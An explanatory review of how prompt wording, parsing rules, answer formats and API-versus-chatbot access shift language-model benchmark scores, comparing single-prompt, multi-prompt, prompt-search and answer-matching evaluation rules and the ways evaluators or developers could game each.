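An evaluator can run every model on one published prompt, run every model on many prompts, use the same software to find a prompt for each model, or change the answer format. Each of these rules prevents some ways of favouring a model but not others.

### One prompt and one parser for all models

Under the simplest rule, the evaluator publishes one prompt template, one parser and one set of model settings, and runs every model with them. This stops developers from searching for a wording that suits their own model or leaving a rival's model with a bad one. The rule also removes differences between implementations, such as those that gave LLaMA-65B two very different MMLU scores. It needs no extra computation, because each model answers each question once.

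Stanford's HELM leaderboards typically limit the choice of prompt wording. HELM's makers said they wanted simple prompts that would steer developers "towards generic language interfaces" and away from "model-specific incantations" (quoted in Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025, *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*).

The drawback is that the chosen prompt may suit some models by accident. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, ran nine open models from 2024 on MMLU-Pro with ten prompts. One prompt began "You must reply with only a single letter" and then told the model to conclude with "The best answer is" and the letter. They hadn't designed it to do harm, but it lowered every model's accuracy well below the usual range, so the lowest scores below presumably come from it. These are the five best models:

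| Model | Lowest of ten prompts | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 69.5% | 72.8% | 73.9% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54.8% | 65.7% | 68.3% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 49.9% | 63.6% | 68.5% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 52.5% | 62.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 49.1% | 59.1% | 62.7% |

Mistral Large ranks second by highest score, third by average and fourth by lowest. An evaluator who had used the single-letter prompt for every model would have treated them all alike and still ranked Mistral Large below a model that it beats on average. Nalbandyan and colleagues call the drop "a curious phenomenon", but the prompt contradicts itself. A model that follows the first half answers with only a letter and no reasoning, and a parser that expects "The best answer is" before the letter may also miss the answer.

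The evaluator can still get around this rule by choosing the prompt after seeing the results. Publishing the prompt before running any model prevents that, but it gives developers time to train on the template. Mizrahi and colleagues note that the reports on several well-known models, including GPT-4 and the first Gemini, omit the prompt templates. They acknowledge that withholding a template can keep it out of training data, though it also makes the scores harder to compare.

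### What a report has to disclose

To reproduce a score, someone else has to be able to rebuild every step from the question to the option that the evaluator credits. That takes at least the following:

- the exact model version, the date of the test, and whether the evaluator used an API, a chatbot or downloaded weights
- the complete prompt as the model received it, with any system prompt, chat template, solved examples, option labels and option order
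- the reasoning setting, the temperature, the limit on reply length and the number of runs per question
- for likelihood scoring, what the evaluator scored and how they corrected for length
- for generated text, the parser's code and what it does when it finds no answer, or the version and prompt of the grading model
- the share of replies that the parser could read, for each model
- the replies themselves, so that others can score them again

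The *SCORE* paper comes close to this standard. It prints its prompts and marks the one reused in the other tests. It also names the model versions and the software used to run them, states the limit of 1,024 tokens per reply, describes the parsing rule and links to the code.

A developer could report every item on this list and still hide a search for a favourable prompt. Aali and colleagues warn that work like theirs could encourage gaming unless evaluators standardise the kinds of prompt they use, report how much they searched, or summarise scores over several prompts. A useful disclosure would include how many wordings the developer tried, on which questions, and whether rival models got the same treatment. Outsiders have no way to check this information.

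### Many wordings for every model

In multi-prompt evaluation, the evaluator runs every model under the same set of wordings and reports a summary. Mizrahi and colleagues proposed three summaries. If $S_{mi}$ is the accuracy of model $m$ under wording $i$, as a fraction, and there are $K$ wordings, the first two are

$$\text{MaxP}_m = \max_i S_{mi} \qquad \text{AvgP}_m = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} S_{mi}$$

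The third, the combined performance score, reduces the maximum according to how far it lies above the average:

$$\text{CPS}_m = \text{MaxP}_m \times \big(1 - (\text{MaxP}_m - \text{AvgP}_m)\big)$$

Here are two invented models under four wordings:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Maximum | Average | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 86% | 82% | 74% | 62% | 86.0% | 76.0% | 77.4% |
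| Model F | 78% | 77% | 76% | 75% | 78.0% | 76.5% | 76.8% |

Model E ranks first on the maximum and the combined score, and Model F ranks first on the average. Mizrahi and colleagues intended the maximum for a company that will build one application and can tune its prompt, though they advise confirming the chosen prompt on new questions. They intended the average for a developer presenting a new model, and the combined score for someone choosing a model for a product with many tasks, where the model must handle whatever users write.

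On most tasks in their data, the top three models under the original instruction were not the models that ranked first by average or maximum score across wordings. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first by maximum score, at 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15%.

Averaging reduces the luck in the choice of wording. Suppose a change of wording typically moves the gap between two models by a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{gap}}$. If the evaluator draws $K$ wordings at random from a large pool, the average gap has a standard deviation of

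$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{gap}}}{\sqrt{K}}$$

If the gap between two models' scores has a standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{gap}}$ of 2 points across wordings, averaging over four wordings reduces the standard error of the mean gap to 1 point, and averaging over 16 reduces it to half a point. Near-copies of one instruction would reduce it much less.

Testing $K$ wordings takes $K$ times as many replies as testing one. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated the average for OpenAI's models with fewer replies by giving each question one randomly chosen wording and scoring the whole set. They repeated this 20 times, but even a single pass gives an unbiased estimate and takes no more replies than an ordinary test. They also found that machine-written paraphrases don't need checking by hand, because removing the faulty ones left the rankings almost unchanged on every task but one. They mostly attribute that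 exception to an error in the benchmark's scoring script.

### A flaw in the combined score

Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues (2025) adopted all three measures in *Evalita-LLM*, an Italian benchmark with ten tasks. Six of the tasks are multiple choice, with six prompts each. They developed the benchmark on six anonymous open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and scored the multiple-choice tasks by likelihood. On sentiment analysis, which involves labelling the mood of a tweet, LLM-6 had the best maximum (72.2), but LLM-5 had the best average (61.9) and combined score (64.5).

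On questions from public-administration FAQs, the measures disagree in a stranger way:

| Model | Maximum | Average | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-5 | 98.0% | 50.6% | 51.5% |
| LLM-2 | 87.8% | 48.5% | 53.3% |

LLM-5 has a higher maximum and average than LLM-2 but a lower combined score, because the formula penalizes a model whose maximum is far above its average. Suppose a model scores 70% under 19 wordings and 95% under a twentieth. Its combined score is 72.4%. If it scored only 85% under the twentieth wording, its combined score would rise to 72.9%. A developer could therefore raise a model's combined score by making it do worse on one prompt, so the score is a poor basis for a ranking.

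The low averages in the table come from the design of the prompts. Two of the six prompts show the options and score the letters, while the other four hide the options and score their text. LLM-5 got 91% and 98% with the first two and about 28% with the other four. An average over all six mixes two different tests, so it is a poor measure of the effect of wording.

The two prompts that show the options differ only in an opening sentence that describes the task, so comparing them isolates a change of wording. On the FAQ questions, adding this sentence raised LLM-4 from 31.9% to 57.4% and LLM-1 from 35.9% to 38.9%, so LLM-4 overtook LLM-1. On university admission tests, the same kind of sentence changed no model's score by more than about four points and did not change the order of the six models. One sentence can therefore change a score substantially under letter scoring, at least for a small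 model on one task.

Running the whole benchmark took 13.6 to 29.3 hours per model on a single graphics processor. That is practical for small models, but the time would grow quickly for large ones that reason at length.

Magnini and colleagues tested prompts on six development models and replaced any prompt that none of the models interpreted well. This is sensible, but it fits the set to those six models, and anyone choosing prompts could use the same procedure to favour a model. The researchers also note that a model's training data may have included a prompt, and that this kind of contamination needs more study.

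### Consistency and worst accuracy

Models with the same average accuracy over many wordings can differ in consistency. If the average is 50%, one model may answer the same half of the questions correctly under every wording, while another may answer each question correctly under only half of the wordings. *SCORE* and a measure called worst accuracy both distinguish these cases.

Nalbandyan and colleagues report a range of accuracies and a consistency rate, which is the share of pairs of replies to the same question that choose the same option:

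$$\text{CR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\text{pairs of replies to question } k \text{ that agree}}{\text{all pairs of replies to question } k}$$

Ten prompts make 45 pairs. If a model chooses B under eight prompts and C under two, its answers match in 29 pairs (28 on B and one on C), so the agreement rate for that question is 29/45, or 64%. The prompts differed in phrasing, in whether they asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in where they placed the question.

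The framework also tests each model with different option orders and with five random seeds at a temperature of 0.7. The seeds make a useful baseline, because they show how often a model disagrees with itself when the prompt stays the same. On MMLU-Pro, the consistency rates were:

| Model | Ten prompts | Five seeds, one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79.8% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 47.9% | 54.4% |
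| Qwen-2 7B | 49.1% | 92.5% |

Changing the prompt altered the two Llama models' answers only slightly more than sampling did. Qwen-2 7B gave nearly the same answers under every seed, so the prompts must have caused the changes in its answers. An accuracy range would not have shown this difference between the models.

Consistency does not measure accuracy. Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B gave consistent answers across prompts at nearly equal rates, 70.8% and 72.0%, but Llama-3.1 was 6.6 points more accurate. A model that always answered A would score 100% on consistency, so a leaderboard that ranked models by consistency alone would be easy to game.

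The full procedure takes 25 runs of MMLU-Pro, or about 300,000 replies per model, and the evaluator still decides which prompts count. Nalbandyan and colleagues disclosed that they left the contradictory single-letter prompt out of their combined results to avoid exaggerating. Without it, Mistral Large's lowest score rose from 49.9% to 59.2%, even though the combined results also included changes in option order and seed. An evaluator with a stake in the ranking could give an equally plausible reason for dropping an unfavorable prompt.

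Worst accuracy is stricter. Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, give a model credit for a question only if it answers correctly under every variant:

$$\text{WAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\;\prod_{j=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[\hat{c}_{kj} = a_k]$$

The product is 1 if all $K$ answers to question $k$ are right and 0 otherwise. The model that gets the same half of the questions right every time scores 50%, while the one that gets each question right half the time scores close to zero. Parupudi used the same idea to measure the share of questions answered correctly in all 26 configurations.

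Goliakova and colleagues tested it on ten models below 10 billion parameters and 17 tasks, using likelihood scoring. They changed only the order of the options and left rewording to future work. First they ran every possible order and recorded the share of questions on which a model's answer ever changed. Then they checked how well cheaper measures predicted that share, using $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none. These are the results with four orders of a four-option question, or five of a five-option one:

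| Measure | $R^2$ with answer changes | $R^2$ with ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Worst accuracy | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Average accuracy | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Average probability of the right letter | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Share of answers that changed in these few orders | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Worst accuracy scored highest when both columns were weighed together, at 0.94, just ahead of average accuracy at 0.93. Part of its link with answer changes is automatic, because it gives a model no credit for a question on which the model's answer ever changes. The probability of the right letter in the original order alone predicted the changes about as well, so an evaluator who can read probabilities can get much of the same information from a single run.

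A model's worst accuracy across wordings can only fall as the evaluator adds more, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same set of wordings. The measure is also unusually easy to manipulate, because an evaluator who wanted to lower a rival model's score would need to find only one wording that makes the parser fail on its replies. If one wording in 20 does this, the model's worst accuracy falls to nearly zero, while its average accuracy falls by at most five percentage points.

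### Estimating the spread for less

PromptEval, which Polo and colleagues introduced in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), reduces the cost of testing many wordings. Picture a grid with a row for each wording and a column for each question. A full test fills in every cell with a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. PromptEval has the model answer only a small sample of the cells and estimates the rest. In its simplest form, it assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on how well wording $i$ works and how hard question $j$ is:

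$$P(\text{right}_{ij}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

A higher $\theta_i$ means a correct answer is more likely on every question under wording $i$, and a higher $\beta_j$ means question $j$ is harder under every wording. Once the evaluator has estimated these values from the sample, the formula gives the probability of a correct answer for each missing cell. The average of each row is the estimated accuracy for that wording, and these averages show how accuracy varies across wordings, including the median and the best and worst few percent.

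Polo and colleagues report accurate estimates of this spread for 100 templates on MMLU, using only as many evaluations as running two templates in full, or 2% of the grid. The method needs so few because it shares information across templates, since a question that is easy under one wording is probably easy under the others too. The simple formula has no term for a question that is easy under one wording and hard under another, so it should estimate the overall spread better than individual answers.

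The lower cost makes a large pool of wordings practical, but somebody still has to write them. A developer can also train a model on many paraphrases of the expected instructions, which would raise its average score. Such a model may well be more reliable for users who phrase their requests differently, so this training isn't necessarily gaming.

### The same prompt search for every model

A shared prompt can handicap a model that needs a different one. Another rule therefore fixes the *search* for a prompt and lets the prompts differ. Aali and colleagues used DSPy, a software framework that treats the instruction and the solved examples as settings to optimise. They compared five methods on six models and seven benchmarks:

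- **HELM baseline:** the standard HELM prompt, without solved examples or a request for reasoning.
- **DSPy layout:** the same instruction in DSPy's structured format.
- **Reasoning:** the DSPy layout with a request to reason step by step.
- **BFRS:** reasoning, plus solved examples that the software picks by random search.
- **MIPROv2:** reasoning, plus a search over both solved examples and instructions written by a language model.

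The two search methods used only training and validation questions, so they couldn't fit a prompt to the test. The table gives each model's average accuracy over the seven benchmarks:

| Model | HELM baseline | DSPy layout | Reasoning | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70.9% | 73.2% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 65.1% | 69.4% | 69.3% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 61.7% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
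| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 59.7% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 59.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 49.3% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 60.4% |

Aali and colleagues report an average gain of 6 percentage points over the baseline. They take each model's best score from the five columns, which slightly inflates the gain by chance. Most of the gain came from asking the models to reason. The DSPy layout alone raised the average over all six models from 60.5% to 61.4%, and asking for reasoning raised it to 66.2%. The searches added almost nothing more. Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, gained more than 12 points, while o3-mini, the only model that reasons by default, gained about two.

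The ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model used its best prompt, but the models are in the same order in all five columns of the table. Differences on single benchmarks mostly averaged out, though the gap between first and last place shrank from 23 points to about 13.

On two of the four multiple-choice benchmarks, both sets of medical exam questions, the order of the models stayed the same. On MMLU-Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini were less than a point apart under the baseline, and Claude led by 4.5 points under MIPROv2. On GPQA, GPT-4o led Llama 3.3 by 45.5% to 40.4% under the baseline, but Llama led by 55.8% to 41.7% in the DSPy layout, even without a request for reasoning or a prompt search. The instruction was the same in both cases, so this reversal came from the structure around it.

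The most expensive search run cost less than $10, but a longer prompt adds to the cost of every question. The request for reasoning and its layout added 164 tokens per question, while BFRS and MIPROv2 added about 1,700 to 1,800, mostly solved examples. For these models, the plain request for reasoning was clearly better value.

The same search can find a better prompt for one model than for another. On MMLU-Pro, the optimisers had only 35 training and 35 validation questions, and Llama 3.3 scored 56.5% with MIPROv2's prompt, eight points below its untuned baseline. Each search ran once, so another run might have found Llama a better prompt. A developer could exploit this by repeating the search for its own model, or by choosing an optimiser and search budget that suit it. The rule therefore needs to fix the number of runs and require a report of every run.

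### Changing the form of the answer

The remaining rules keep the questions but change what the model has to write. Nowak and colleagues replace the option letters with identical dashes and tell the model to repeat its chosen option word for word. A small embedding model then compares the reply with the options, and the closest option counts as the answer. Without letters, the model can't favour one letter over another, and scoring a right answer no longer depends on the parser finding a letter.

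NonsenseQA tests how far models rely on letters and positions. It has 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options and an arbitrary "correct" answer, so guessing should score about 25%. When the correct answer was in the same position in all the test questions and the five solved examples, some of the 13 open models scored above 95% with ordinary letter labels by following the pattern. When dashes replaced the letters and models answered with the full text of an option, eight of the 13 averaged about 25%.

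On real benchmarks, they moved the correct answer from position to position and measured the variance in each model's accuracy. The table gives the variance under the new format divided by the variance under the old one, averaged over the models:

| Benchmark | Variance ratio |
|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.11 |
| INCLUDE, four languages | 0.23 |
| ARC | 0.33 |
| GPQA | 0.49 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.99 |

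Over all five, the ratio is 0.33, meaning the new format cut variation to about a third. GPQA may be the most realistic case, because its solved examples were left unchanged. On MMLU-Pro, the new format made no difference on average, but only because one distilled DeepSeek model had a ratio of 0.04. Without that model, the average would be about 1.3, meaning slightly more variation under the new format.

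Nowak and colleagues report only a small loss of accuracy, and the new format took about 3% more time on the one model they timed. But they used a single instruction throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that the format keeps rankings the same when the instruction is reworded. The format also depends on an instruction to copy the option exactly, which some models follow better than others. On MMLU-Pro, the first parsing rule handled over 95% of replies from most models, but only 73% and 84% from two DeepSeek models. An evaluator could still favour a model through the wording of that instruction or the parser's fallback rules.

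A more radical change is to hide the options. In *Answer matching outperforms multiple choice for language model evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the model answers freely and a second language model checks whether its answer matches the correct one. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, recent grading models, even small ones, agreed with human graders about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Multiple-choice scores agreed much less with the human grades, and several models changed rank when scored by answer matching.

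Answer matching removes option order, labels and guessing, but it doesn't work for questions that depend on their options. One ARC question asks which of these will form new soil the fastest, and the options are a rotting log, a running stream, a rock in a garden and breaking waves. Without the options, it has no single answer. An evaluator who uses answer matching has to leave such questions out, and the choice of which to exclude can favour a model. The method also needs an extra model call for every reply, and the choice of grader can shift scores, as it did when Hua and colleagues had Gemini grade its own answers. The instruction can also still change the answer the model reaches.

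### Which wording represents real use

None of these rules specifies whose wording the test should imitate. A company that sends every request through one tested template has good reason to care about a model's highest score across wordings. But members of the public usually type questions into a chatbot without lettered options or a required closing line.

The chatbot also adds text that the user never sees. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the company's API and its website, to measure how much the route to a model matters. They ran the tests between March and May 2026. The questions came from nine benchmarks, including a condensed set of 858 drawn from MMLU, ARC and four others. They asked every question five times by each route, each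 time in a fresh chat, and extracted the answers from both sets of replies in the same way.

On average, accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API. Repeated answers to the same question also matched in correctness 2.1 points more often. For ChatGPT, the accuracy gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. The extraction step found an answer in 99.9% of replies, so parse failures can't explain much of the gap.

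The evaluators' wording can't explain the gap between API and chatbot scores either, since it was the same for both. Hidden system prompts might explain it. Wang and colleagues tried adding publicly circulated versions of these prompts and varied the sampling and reasoning settings. Some of these changes moved the API scores, but none reliably closed the gap. The companies don't reveal exactly which version of a model the chatbot uses, so part of the gap may come from the models themselves.

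Even a perfectly documented API score may therefore differ by a few points from the chatbot's score. The gap also varied between systems and benchmarks, and it could change the systems' ranking. Ku's three prompts changed the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 by only 0.2 points on a law exam. The tests are too different for a strict comparison, but for the best current models, the choice between the API and the chatbot may matter more than a modest rewording of the instruction.

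None of the prompt sets described here is a sample of what users write. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote most of the paraphrases for Mizrahi and colleagues, Nalbandyan and colleagues chose ten prompts, and Magnini and colleagues built six templates from fixed parts. Averaging over such a set does not represent varied users, because it gives the same weight to a phrasing that thousands of people use and to one that nobody would type.
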